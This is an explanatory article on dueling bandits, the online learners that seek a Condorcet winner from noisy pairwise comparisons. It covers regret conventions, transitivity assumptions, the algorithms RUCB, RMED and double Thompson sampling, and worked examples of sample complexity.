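# Condorcet winners in dueling bandits, and how corrupted feedback misleads the learners that seek them

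## What are a dueling bandit and a Condorcet winner?

A dueling bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list, sees which wins a comparison, and tries to find the best one. The learner is usually software, and the comparisons usually come from people, such as a shopper choosing between two products or a survey respondent choosing between two answers. In most research, "best" means the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others more than half the time.

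Each comparison gives the learner one bit of information, which can be wrong. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) describes such yes-or-no feedback as extremely prone to errors that reverse the true result. The harm these errors do depends on the learner's goal and its assumptions about the options.

### Comparisons instead of scores

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009) give the example of a search engine that a vendor installs on a new customer's internal network. The engine ships with several ranking methods and has to find out which works best on this customer's documents. Scoring each method by its clicks can mislead because people tend to click on results near the top of a page whether or not those results are relevant, as Yue and Joachims (2009) point out in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling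 Bandits Problem*. Nobody has a reliable way to infer a numerical score for a page of results, such as 5.6, from a user's behavior.

A comparison is easier to get. The search engine merges the results of two ranking methods into one list, a technique called interleaving, and records which results the user clicks. In one version, the winner is the method that supplied the first result the user clicks. Comparisons also help in surveys and taste tests, because most people can answer "do you prefer A or B?" more readily than they can score A and B from 0 to 10.

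The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit," a slang term for a slot machine. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of machines, pulls one arm at a time and receives a numerical payoff. Each time the gambler plays the machine that has paid best so far, they give up a chance to try one that might pay better. The dueling version has the same dilemma, but the gambler doesn't receive numerical payoffs.

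The idea of a candidate who would beat every rival one on one goes back to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who rediscovered it in the late eighteenth century. The dueling bandit problem dates from 2009, when Yue and colleagues posed it for a finite list of options and Yue and Joachims posed it for a continuous range.

### Arms, duels and gaps

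The learner has K options, called *arms*. In each round it chooses two arms, i and j, and a *duel* between them reveals only the winner. Arm i wins with probability p(i,j), and arm j wins with probability p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j). When a comparison can end in a tie, some researchers give each arm half a point. Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, that this is equivalent on average to breaking the tie with a coin toss.

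The table of all these probabilities is the *preference matrix*. The learner is not given this matrix and can only estimate its entries from wins and losses. In the basic problem, the matrix stays the same and each duel's result is drawn from it independently. The *horizon*, T, is the number of rounds the learner plays.

Arm i "beats" arm j when p(i,j) is above 1/2, meaning that i wins more than half of their duels in the long run. An arm that wins each duel with probability 0.55 still loses about 45 in 100, so the worse arm can easily win most of a short run of duels. The closer the probability is to 1/2, the more duels it takes to tell which arm is better. At exactly 1/2, no number of duels can identify a better arm, because neither beats the other.

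The *Condorcet winner* is the arm that beats every other arm, if there is one. There can't be two, because each would have to beat the other, and p(i,j) and p(j,i) add up to 1. The *gap* Δi of any other arm i is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats arm i, minus 1/2. The smallest gap is Δmin.

Many of the original papers print the matrix with 1/2 already subtracted, which can mislead readers. In the six-arm example in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* (Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, 2018), an entry of 0.08 means that the row's arm wins 58% of its duels with the column's arm.

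### A winner with a circle beneath it

Take four arms, W, X, Y and Z, with the following probabilities that the arm in the row beats the arm in the column:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **X** | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| **Y** | 0.40 | 0.05 | – | 0.60 |
| **Z** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |

W is the Condorcet winner because every entry in its row is above 1/2. The gaps are 0.05 for X and 0.10 for both Y and Z, so Δmin is 0.05 and X is the hardest arm to tell apart from the winner.

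The other three arms have no clear order, since X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. There is no clear second-best arm, but W is still the winner because the definition depends only on W's own row. If the 0.95 in X's row were 0.05, W would still win. Bengs and colleagues give a starker example, in which one arm beats the other three with certainty while those three beat one another in a cycle with probability 0.9.

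W also wins without being the strongest opponent of any other arm. Y loses to W 60% of the time but to X 95% of the time, and X does slightly worse against Z than against W. The most lopsided results in a set of duels may therefore not involve the Condorcet winner at all. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) call the condition that the Condorcet winner be every other arm's strongest opponent "arguably quite strong", and note that it can fail even when the arms do have a complete order.

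### When there is no winner

Without W, the other three arms in the table have no Condorcet winner, because each loses to one of the other two. W remains the Condorcet winner no matter which of the other arms are removed. The simplest example of a set of arms with no Condorcet winner has three arms, A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6.

A circle like this can arise from pooling people who disagree, even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a search engine has three equally common kinds of user. The first kind ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. If each duel goes to a user picked at random, A beats B with probability 2/3, because the first and third kinds both prefer A to B. Likewise, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

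A small change in one probability can eliminate a Condorcet winner. In the six-arm matrix of Sui and colleagues, arm A beats the other five with probabilities from 0.53 to 0.61. In their next table, A's probability of beating C falls from 0.54 to 0.48 and the other fourteen pairs stay the same. A now loses to C, C loses to B and B loses to A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

For such cases, researchers have proposed other definitions of the best arm. One is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average probability of beating the others. The Condorcet winner is still the usual target.

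### What a wrong choice costs

A learner has to play poor arms in order to find out that they are poor. *Regret* is the price of doing so: the loss, added up over all rounds, from playing arms other than the Condorcet winner. Yue and colleagues defined two forms of it. If the learner plays arms i and j in some round, then

- strong regret for the round is Δi + Δj, so both arms count;
- weak regret for the round is the smaller of Δi and Δj, so only the better arm counts.

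The Condorcet winner's gap is zero, so weak regret is zero whenever the winner is one of the two arms. Strong regret is zero only when the learner duels the winner against itself. Dueling an arm against itself gives the learner no information, but the rules allow it so that the learner can commit to an arm.

In the four-arm example, one round of X against Y costs 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 in strong regret and 0.05 in weak regret.

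Whether weak or strong regret makes sense depends on what the user experiences. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives food delivery as a case for weak regret, because a customer who sees two restaurants loses nothing if one of them is her favorite. Strong regret fits interleaved search results better, because every result from the worse ranking method takes a place that the better one could have filled.

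The papers do not agree on how to write regret down, and a reader who compares their numbers directly will go wrong. Yue and colleagues and Sui and colleagues add the two gaps. Bengs and colleagues and Saha and Gaillard take the average, which is half as much. Bengs and colleagues then reserve the word "strong" for the larger of the two gaps, though they observe that some papers use it for the average. Chen and Frazier count rounds and ignore gaps: a round costs 1 in strong regret unless both arms are the winner, and 1 in weak regret unless at least one arm is. Here is what a single round costs under each convention:

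| Duel | Sum of gaps | Average of gaps | Smaller gap (weak) | Rounds counted, strong | Rounds counted, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| W against Y | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X against X | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| W against W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor of two between the sum and the average doesn't matter for how regret scales with the horizon. Counting rounds changes more, since an arm that barely loses to the winner then adds as much regret as one that loses nearly every time. If a learner wrongly settles on X and plays it against itself for 1,000 rounds, its strong regret is 100 by the sum, 50 by the average and 1,000 by the count.

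Whatever the convention, a learner that settles on the Condorcet winner stops accumulating strong regret, so its average regret per round falls toward zero. A learner stuck on X keeps accumulating regret at the same rate.

The learner can't determine its regret from the results, either. A duel between X and Y gives information about p(X,Y), which is 0.95, but the regret for that round depends on the gaps between W and each of X and Y, and W wasn't in the duel. Sui and colleagues treat this mismatch between regret and feedback as one of the main difficulties of the problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner at least observes the reward of each pull.

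Saad and colleagues count the duels a learner needs to identify the Condorcet winner with a chosen probability of being right, rather than measuring its regret. Every duel counts equally, whichever arms take part.

### Stronger assumptions: hidden scores and transitive orders

The existence of a Condorcet winner is itself an assumption, but a fairly mild one. The first papers assumed a good deal more.

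Yue and Joachims supposed that every option has a hidden value, which the learner never observes, and that the probability of winning a duel depends only on the difference between the two values. The best-known model of this type is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each arm i a positive score μi and sets

p(i,j) = μi / (μi + μj).

Given three arms with scores 4, 2 and 1, the first would then beat the second with probability 4/6, or 2/3, the second would beat the third with the same probability, and the first would beat the third with a higher probability, 4/5.

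Hidden scores rule out circles. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X has a higher score than Z, so Z can't beat X. The scores also constrain the probabilities, because under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply. In the four-arm example, W beats X at odds of 55 to 45 and X beats Y at odds of 95 to 5, so under the model W would beat Y at odds of about 23 to 1, a probability of 0.96. The true probability is 0.60. Four arms have six pairs and so six free probabilities, but Bradley-Terry has only three free numbers to fit them, because multiplying all four scores by the same factor doesn't change the probabilities.

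Yue and colleagues made looser assumptions. The first was a *total order*, a ranking in which every arm beats all the arms below it. The second was *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if i ranks above j and j ranks above k, then i is at least as likely to beat k as it is to beat j, and at least as likely to beat k as j is. Bradley-Terry satisfies both conditions. The researchers also assumed the *stochastic triangle inequality*, under which i's margin over k is at most the sum of i's margin over j and j's margin over k, where a margin is the probability of winning minus 1/2.

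A few small cases show how far apart these assumptions lie. Each one below meets one condition fewer than the one above it.

| Arms and probabilities | Bradley-Terry | Strong transitivity | Total order | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 4, 2 and 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A beats B 0.6, B beats C 0.6, A beats C 0.8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| W, X and Y only | no | no | yes | yes |
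| W, X, Y and Z | no | no | no | yes |
| X, Y and Z only | no | no | no | no |

In the second case, the Bradley-Terry model would give A a 0.69 probability of beating C, not 0.8. In the third, W, X and Y can be ranked, but strong transitivity would require W to beat Y at least 95% of the time.

Over time, researchers have moved to the weaker assumptions lower in this table. In *Beat the Mean Bandit* (2011), two years after their first paper, Yue and Joachims allowed for preferences that violate strong transitivity. One hidden-score model assumes that the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference between two scores. Saha and Gaillard call this model "overly restrictive in practice" and the Condorcet assumption much weaker. According to Saad and colleagues, most work on dueling bandits now assumes a Condorcet winner, and some of it still assumes a total order as well.

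The stronger assumptions are useful because they let a learner draw conclusions about pairs it has never tried. A learner that assumes a total order may conclude that X beats Z after seeing X beat Y and Y beat Z. In the four-arm example that conclusion is false, since Z wins 60% of its duels with X. A learner that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists cannot draw a conclusion about X and Z until it has compared them directly. It can still rule out an arm as the Condorcet winner once it is sure that the arm loses to at least one other arm, even if the other arm is not the winner either.

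## How does a learner find the Condorcet winner through repeated duels?

A learner gains no information from the only kind of round without strong regret, so every informative round adds to its regret. A learner that commits too early may pick the wrong arm and incur regret in every later round, while one that keeps testing incurs regret from tests it no longer needs. Bandit researchers call this the tension between exploration and exploitation.

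Suppose a learner in the four-arm example runs 100 duels between W and X and commits to whichever arm is ahead. X wins more than half of those duels about 13% of the time, and the learner then plays X against itself in every later round. Measuring regret from here on as the average of the two gaps, this mistake adds 0.05 a round, or 50,000 over a million rounds. Another 1,000 duels between W and X would have added only 25 to the regret and cut the chance of the mistake to less than one in a thousand.

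### What a duel between losers buys

With 64 arms there are 2,016 pairs, and only 63 of them include the Condorcet winner. A learner that tests every pair until the result is clear uses nearly all its duels on pairs that exclude the winner, so its regret grows with the square of the number of arms.

In the four-arm example, Y against Z has the highest regret of any pair, at 0.10 a round, and its results give no information about W. Such duels can still rule out the loser, and they do so faster when the pair is more lopsided. A few dozen duels with X are enough to rule out Y, because X beats Y 95% of the time, but it would take hundreds with W, which beats Y only 60% of the time.

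The waste comes from long series of duels between poor arms that are almost equal. Yue and colleagues describe three poor arms that lose to the best arm nearly every time, but in a duel between any two of them, one wins only slightly more than half the time. A knockout tournament, a standard way to find the largest item in a list from unreliable comparisons, may put these three in one group and repeat their duels until a winner is clear. If the margin between them is m, that takes on the order of 1/m² duels, each with close to the highest possible regret. Since m can be arbitrarily small, the total regret has no upper limit.

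### Elimination: discard an arm once it looks beaten

The earliest algorithms explore first, permanently removing losing arms until one is left, and then play that arm against itself until the horizon T. They need T in advance because it determines how much evidence they require before removing an arm. They are usually designed to have a 1/T chance of ever removing the best arm. Such a mistake could cause regret proportional to T, but at that probability it adds only a constant to the expected regret.

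Interleaved Filter, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009, works as follows:

1. It picks one arm at random as the candidate.
2. The candidate duels each remaining arm once, then each of them again, and so on. The algorithm keeps a win rate for each pair, with a margin of √(ln(TK²)/n) after n duels.
3. If the candidate's win rate against some arm is above 1/2 by more than the margin, the algorithm removes that arm.
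4. If the candidate's win rate against some arm is below 1/2 by more than the margin, the algorithm removes the candidate. The arm that beat it becomes the new candidate, and all the counts start again from zero.

Having the candidate duel its opponents in turn keeps the learner from spending many duels on two losing arms that are nearly equal. A poor candidate will soon lose to a much better arm, which ends all of its other contests, including any close ones.

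With high probability, this version's regret is provably O(K log K · log T / Δmin), meaning at most a constant multiple of that expression once T is large. Telling two arms apart takes a number of duels proportional to log T divided by the square of the gap between them. Each duel adds regret roughly equal to the gap, so each comparison adds about log T / Δmin. The algorithm goes through about log K candidates and makes up to K comparisons for each, which accounts for the factor K log K.

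A second version removes the log K factor by pruning. When a candidate is defeated, the algorithm also discards every arm the candidate was leading, even if the lead was inconclusive. This reduces the expected regret to O(K log T / Δmin).

Pruning relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which the four-arm example violates. Suppose T is a million and Y is the first candidate. X conclusively defeats Y after about 80 duels. Y wins only 40% of its duels with W, but in about one run out of 40, Y will be ahead of W by luck after 80 duels, and the algorithm then prunes W. If strong transitivity held, W would win at least 95% of its duels with Y, making a lucky lead for Y almost impossible. Without pruning, W is safe in this example because the algorithm removes an arm only after it loses conclusively.

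Beat the Mean, from 2011, relaxes the assumption. It scores each arm by its win rate against arms drawn at random from the current list, rather than testing one candidate against everyone. For each duel, it picks the arm with the fewest recorded duels and updates only that arm's record. When the worst arm's score is below the best arm's by more than their combined margins, the algorithm removes the worst arm. It also deletes every duel against that arm from the other records, so that each score again measures performance against only the remaining arms.

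The true scores in the four-arm example are below. An arm may draw itself as an opponent, which counts as 1/2.

| Arms in the list | W | X | Y | Z | Next to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.388 | 0.475 | Y |
| W, X, Z | 0.550 | 0.450 | – | 0.500 | X |
| W, Z | 0.550 | – | – | 0.450 | Z |

X starts with the best score because it beats Y so heavily. That doesn't hurt W, because the algorithm removes the worst arm rather than selecting the best. The scores in any list average 1/2, since p(i,j) and p(j,i) add up to 1, and the Condorcet winner's true score is always above 1/2. Its true score is therefore never the lowest, though an unlucky run of duels may make it look that way.

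To protect against such runs, Beat the Mean widens its margins by a factor of 3γ². The user has to supply γ, which measures how far the preferences depart from strong transitivity. A γ of 1 means that strong transitivity holds. With high probability, the algorithm's regret is O(γ⁷ K log T / Δmin).

In simulations with γ = 1.3 and up to 500 arms, *Beat the Mean Bandit* reports that its algorithm's regret rises in proportion to the number of arms, while Interleaved Filter's regret rises faster. The simulated preferences make each arm most likely to lose to the one ranked just above it, so Interleaved Filter can move up the ranking almost one place at a time, running a new round of duels at each step.

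Few users would know γ, and real values can be large. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) measured γ on sets of search-ranking methods at 4.85 for 16 arms, 11.6 for 32 and 47.3 for 64. The bound includes γ to the seventh power, so a γ of 4.85 multiplies it by about 63,000. Zoghi and colleagues also warn that setting γ too low can lead the algorithm to the arm with the best average instead of the Condorcet winner.

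The four-arm example would need γ of at least 4.5, because X beats Y by 0.45 and W beats Y by only 0.10. With γ = 4.5 and a horizon of a million duels, Beat the Mean would need about 27 million duels to remove its first arm, so it would reach the horizon with all four arms still in the list and return X, the arm with the highest score. With γ = 1 and the tighter confidence margins that go with it, about 7,200 duels would be enough to remove Y, though the result would have no guarantee.

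### Confidence bounds: RUCB, step by step

Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) never permanently eliminates an arm. It assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it doesn't need the horizon in advance. The final version is by Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014). RUCB adapts a classic bandit method that judges each arm by the highest value plausible given its results so far, so an arm with little data can still rate highly.

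In each round t, RUCB does the following:

1. It reads its win table, in which w(i,j) is the number of times arm i has beaten arm j. N(i,j) is the number of duels between them.
2. For every pair it computes an upper bound on the chance that i beats j: u(i,j) = w(i,j)/N(i,j) + √(α ln t / N(i,j)). The user chooses α, which must be above 1/2. An arm's bound against itself is exactly 1/2, and a pair with no duels gets a bound well above that.
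3. It forms a candidate set of all arms whose upper bound is at least 1/2 against every other arm. These are the arms that could still be the Condorcet winner.
4. It picks a champion. A sole candidate becomes champion automatically, and RUCB remembers it as the presumed best arm for as long as it stays in the candidate set. If there are several candidates, the presumed best arm becomes champion with probability 1/2 and the others share the remaining half equally. With no presumed best arm, all candidates have the same chance. If the candidate set is empty, RUCB picks any arm at random.
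5. It picks as opponent the arm j with the highest upper bound u(j, champion). The champion itself is eligible, with its bound of 1/2, but can't win a tie.
6. The two arms duel, and RUCB adds the result to the win table.

Step 3 resolves uncertainty in favor of a potential champion, so an arm can easily become champion. Step 5 resolves it in favor of the rivals, so the champion has to face the arm with the best remaining chance of beating it. A champion duels itself only after every rival's upper bound against it has fallen below 1/2.

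RUCB can also return to an arm it has stopped choosing. If two arms stop dueling, N(i,j) stays fixed while ln t keeps rising, so the margin slowly widens until RUCB tests the pair again. An elimination algorithm never retests an arm it has dropped, so false results can make it discard the Condorcet winner permanently.

### RUCB on the four arms

Suppose each of the six pairs has had 1,000 duels, the observed rates equal the true ones, and α is 0.6. With t at 6,000, the margin is √(0.6 × 8.70 / 1,000), or about 0.072. Adding it to each entry of the preference matrix gives these upper bounds for the row's arm against the column's:

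| | W | X | Y | Z | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.672 | 0.672 | yes |
| **X** | 0.522 | 0.500 | 1.022 | 0.472 | no |
| **Y** | 0.472 | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0.672 | no |
| **Z** | 0.472 | 0.672 | 0.472 | 0.500 | no |

(RUCB doesn't cap the bounds at 1.)

W is the only candidate left. X drops out because the upper bound on its chance of beating Z is 0.472, which is below 0.5. Its upper bound against W is still 0.522, so duels with W alone would not have ruled it out. Z beats X in 60% of their duels, while W beats X in only 55%, so duels with Z rule X out about four times as quickly.

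The total regret from these 6,000 duels is 375, and 250 of that came from pairs without W. RUCB wouldn't normally spread its duels so evenly.

W is now champion, and RUCB chooses the opponent with the highest bound in the W column. That is X, at 0.522, ahead of W's own 0.500, so the next duel is W against X. The learner has already ruled out X as the Condorcet winner, but it hasn't yet confirmed that W beats X. If X keeps winning 45% of the time, its bound falls below 1/2 after about 1,130 more duels, which add about 28 to the regret. W's own entry is then the highest in the column, and RUCB pairs W with itself.

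After that, W duels itself in most rounds. Occasionally the growth of ln t raises X's bound back to 1/2, and one more duel with W lowers it again. These extra duels total about 1,190 by round one million. Y and Z would not face W again until about round 17 million.

Published copies of the algorithm differ on when an arm may duel itself. The 2014 original bans choosing the champion as its own opponent only when there is a tie. *Dueling Bandit*, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues, reprints the pseudocode with a broader instruction to "ensure" that the two arms differ. Taken literally, that would stop W from ever dueling itself. Every round would then add at least 0.025 to the regret, which would grow in proportion to T. The original proof depends on rounds in which the Condorcet winner duels itself.

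### Why RUCB avoids testing every pair

The 2013 version of RUCB kept no record of a presumed best arm, and its bound summed a regret term for every pair of arms, which gives O(K² log T). Adding that record reduced the bound to O(K log T).

Once every confidence bound is accurate, RUCB at some point pairs W with itself. That can happen only if all the other arms have upper bounds below 1/2 against W, so W is then the sole candidate and becomes the presumed best arm. It keeps that status because its upper bounds never fall below its true win rates, which are all above 1/2. From then on, whenever there is more than one candidate, W has at least an even chance of being champion. On average, this allows at most about one duel without W for every duel between W and another arm. W duels arm j at most 4α ln T / Δj² times, so the total is a sum over K − 1 arms instead of all the pairs.

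The bound on expected regret, which holds for α above 1, has the leading term

Σ 2α(Δj + 4Δmax) / Δj² · ln T,

where the sum runs over all arms except the winner and Δmax is the largest gap. In the four-arm example this comes to 560α ln T, or more than 7,700 at a million rounds. It is a loose bound. The learner in the example, even after 1,000 duels of every pair, had spent about 400 by the time it first paired W with itself.

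The choice of α shows how far practice is from the proofs. The high-probability guarantee begins only after a number of rounds that depends on α. For four arms and a 10% chance of failure, that number is about 7 when α is 2 and about 1.8 quadrillion when α is 0.6. But a larger α also widens the margin. With α = 2, the margin in the example would be 0.132, so X and Z would still be candidates after 1,000 duels of each pair.

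In their experiments, Zoghi and colleagues set α to 0.51, and RUCB did well even though its guarantee would begin even later at that value. They ran it 100 times on sets of 16, 32 and 64 search-ranking methods, for up to 4.5 million rounds. Its average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, and even its worst run did better than SAVAGE's best. SAVAGE is an elimination algorithm that draws pairs at random and drops an arm once it clearly loses to any other. The regret of Beat the Mean was still growing in proportion to time when the experiment ended.

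The weaker assumption also suits this kind of data. The researchers took subsets of every size from the 64 methods, and more than 97% had a Condorcet winner. The share with a total order fell quickly as the subsets grew, because more of them contained a cycle.

### RMED: add up the evidence against each arm

RUCB excludes an arm when one opponent has clearly beaten it, and ignores the rest of its record. Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence, or RMED, adds up all of an arm's losing records. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, measure each one with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard it is to mistake one probability for another. For a win rate p compared with 1/2, it is

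d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

Arm i's score is the sum of N(i,j) · d over every opponent j that has won at least half of its duels against i. The higher the score, the less likely the arm is to be the Condorcet winner. An arm stays in contention while its score exceeds the lowest score by no more than ln t plus a small allowance for the number of arms.

After 1,000 duels of each pair in the four-arm example, W has a score of 0, X has 25, Z has 40 and Y has 515. The cutoff is about 10, so only W is still in contention. X's losses to W account for only 5 of its 25 points, which would not have ruled it out. The other 20 come from its losses to Z. Because W is also ahead of every other arm, RMED immediately pairs W with itself and skips the 1,130 duels with X that RUCB would play from the same position.

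The basic version, RMED1, takes the arms in contention in turn and usually has each one duel the current leader. A second version, RMED2, looks for the opponent that can rule an arm out at the lowest regret. It divides the regret of a duel by the divergence for that pair. In the four-arm example:

- X is the best opponent for Y, and rules it out at about a sixteenth of the regret that W would take.
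- Z is the best opponent for X, by a smaller margin.
- W is the best opponent for Z.

RMED1's regret has a leading term of about 10 ln T here. For a simplified version of RMED2 that fixes its choice of opponents early and has to know the horizon, the researchers proved a bound with a leading term of about 6.4 ln T. This is the lowest that any consistently good algorithm can reach on this matrix in the long run. The limit is the same whether or not the arms have a total order, as Bengs and colleagues note in their survey.

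Choosing opponents this carefully seldom helps on real data. In tests by Komiyama and colleagues, RMED2 did much better than RMED1 on an artificial matrix where three losers beat one another in a circle 90% of the time and each loses to the winner only 60% of the time. On all the other datasets, RMED1 did better, and its regret was less than half of RUCB's. One of these datasets recorded the preferences of 5,000 people in Japan over 16 kinds of sushi, and its Condorcet winner was medium-fatty tuna. On a set of 16 search-ranking methods, always choosing the winner as the opponent raised long-run regret by less than 1.2%.

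### Double Thompson sampling: draw a plausible matrix

In Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933, the learner keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity, draws one value from each distribution, and acts as if those values were true. The learner sometimes tests uncertain options because the values drawn for them are sometimes high, but it almost never tests clearly bad ones.

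Dueling makes this harder, because an arm's duel with itself gives no information. A learner that wrongly paired an arm with itself would keep the same beliefs and could repeat the mistake in the next round. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, address this by sampling twice in each round. To choose the first arm, the learner considers only the arms that could beat the most others according to RUCB's upper bounds. It draws a win probability for every pair of arms and picks the candidate that beats the most others in that draw. To choose the second arm, it draws new probabilities of each other arm beating the first and picks the arm with the highest, with the first arm itself entered at 1/2. It skips arms that have already clearly beaten the first, since another duel with them would reveal little.

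The upper bounds in the first step guard against an arm that loses to the Condorcet winner but beats the other arms by a wide margin. In Wu and Liu's example, the Condorcet winner beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, and a runner-up beats all the rest with certainty. In most draws the runner-up would beat more arms than the winner would, so without the bounds the learner could keep choosing it first for a long time.

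From the same position in the four-arm example, double Thompson sampling pairs W with itself almost immediately. X becomes the opponent only when its drawn value against W is above 1/2, which happens less than once in a thousand rounds. In tests on five search-ranking methods with a Condorcet winner, averaged over 500 runs, double Thompson sampling had lower regret than RUCB and RMED1. Wu and Liu also observed that the upper bounds seldom removed an arm in practice, though their proof relies on these bounds.

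### How the regret bounds compare

| Algorithm | What it assumes | Needs T? | How its regret bound grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter, with pruning | total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | yes | K log T / Δmin |
| Beat the Mean | total order, relaxed transitivity with known γ, triangle inequality | yes | γ⁷ K log T / Δmin |
| RUCB | Condorcet winner | no | K Δmax log T / Δmin² at worst |
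| RMED1 | Condorcet winner | no | K log T / Δmin at worst |
| Double Thompson sampling | Condorcet winner, no exact ties | no | K log T + K² log log T |

All five bounds grow with the logarithm of the horizon, so going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles the main term. The gaps matter much more. When they are all equal, the first four bounds are inversely proportional to the gap, so halving it doubles these bounds.

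When the gaps are unequal, the order can change. As Zoghi and colleagues point out, the bounds for Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean are calculated as if every arm had the smallest gap, while RUCB's bound uses each arm's own gap. RUCB's bound is therefore lower when most arms are well behind the winner, and Interleaved Filter's is lower when most arms are close to the winner and a few are far behind. Double Thompson sampling is harder to compare because Wu and Liu measure regret by how many other arms each chosen arm beats, regardless of the size of the gaps.

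These formulas describe very long runs, and at ordinary sizes the supposedly minor terms can be larger. For 64 arms and a million rounds, K log T is about 880 and K² log log T is about 10,750. If both terms had the same constant, K log T would not exceed K² log log T until T reached about 10¹⁶⁵. RMED has a similar problem with a term that doesn't depend on T but can grow exponentially with the number of arms. When Komiyama and colleagues removed the allowance that keeps this term small, the regret with 128 arms was 100 times the regret with 16.

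## How many duels does it take to be sure of the winner?

The number of duels a learner needs to tell two arms apart depends on the gap between them and on the allowed chance of error.

### One pair of arms

Suppose one arm beats another with probability 1/2 + Δ. After n duels, it has on average nΔ wins more than half. Luck typically shifts the count by about √n/2 wins either way. For W against X in the four-arm example, Δ is 0.05:

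| Duels | W's average wins above half | Typical shift from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 20 |

Quadrupling the number of duels only doubles the ratio of the lead to the typical shift due to luck. The learner needs z²/(4Δ²) duels to make the lead z times as large as that shift, so halving the gap Δ quadruples the number of duels needed.

The chance of error falls much faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the better arm has at most an exp(−2nΔ²) chance of being behind after n duels. Setting this equal to an acceptable error δ gives

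n = ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

When δ is 1%, this comes to 921 duels for W against X, 230 for a pair with a win probability of 0.60, and 12 for X against Y. Every additional 461 duels between W and X divide the bound on the error probability by ten.

No test can do much better. Each duel shifts the odds that the win rate is its true value p rather than 1/2, and the logarithm of those odds rises by d(p) on average, the same divergence that RMED adds up. When p is near 1/2, d(p) is close to 2Δ², so reaching odds of 1/δ to 1 takes about ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²) duels, the same number as before.

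A learner that doesn't know Δ can't fix n in advance. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses a test that continues until the win rate differs from 1/2 by more than √(ln(2n(n+1)/δ)/(2n)). This margin is wide enough that the learner can check after every duel. If the observed win rate matches the true one, the test takes about 4,400 duels to separate W from X, compared with 921 when n is fixed in advance.

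### Why a long run needs log T / Δ² duels per rival

Elimination algorithms usually allow an error probability of δ = 1/T, which requires on the order of log T / Δ² duels for each rival.

Komiyama and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every matrix. Their argument compares the real matrix with an altered one in which X narrowly beats W and Z, making X the Condorcet winner, and all other probabilities stay the same. Such an algorithm must mostly stop playing X under the real matrix, but under the altered one it may do so with a probability of only about 1/T. Only the duels of X against W and Z have different probabilities under the two matrices, so their results must favor the real matrix by odds of about T to 1.

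The evidence can come from either opponent or both. In a run of a million rounds, ruling out X takes about 2,760 duels with W or 690 with Z. Multiplying the number of duels by the regret from each one, and taking the cheapest opponent for every loser, gives a lower bound on total regret:

Σi minj (Δi + Δj) / (2 d(p(i,j))) · ln T,

where i runs over the losers and j over the arms that beat i. In the four-arm example the terms are 3.7 for X through Z, 0.15 for Y through X, and 2.5 for Z through W. They add up to the 6.4 ln T that the simplified version of RMED2 achieves.

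When duels against the winner rule out every loser with the least regret, the bound is roughly the sum of ln T / (4Δi) over the losers. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) omit the gap from the numerator when they restate the bound in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, so their printed formula grows with 1/Δi², although they correctly conclude that the bound grows with 1/Δi.

The opponent that can rule out an arm in the fewest duels may not be the one that adds the least regret. Komiyama and colleagues give a matrix for six ranking methods from a preprint archive's search engine, in which the winner beats the fourth arm 54% of the time and the second arm beats it 55% of the time. The second arm can rule out the fourth in about two-thirds as many duels as the winner needs, but each of those duels adds more than twice as much regret.

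### Proving that W beats everyone

In *identification*, a learner is measured by the number of duels it uses rather than by its regret. It stops when it has enough evidence and names an arm, which must be the Condorcet winner with probability at least 1 − δ on any matrix that has one.

The direct proof that W is the winner is to show that it beats each rival. Up to constants, this takes

log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δi²

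duels. In the four-arm example the sum is 400 + 100 + 100, so the cost is 600·log(1/δ).

The learner doesn't know at the start which arm is the Condorcet winner, W, so Wang and Ding's algorithm uses knockout tournaments to find a candidate. It starts with any arm as champion, divides the others into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and holds a knockout in each block. Each block's winner then faces the champion. Wherever W starts, it becomes the candidate if it wins its own contests. A wrong result between two other arms only changes which arm W meets later.

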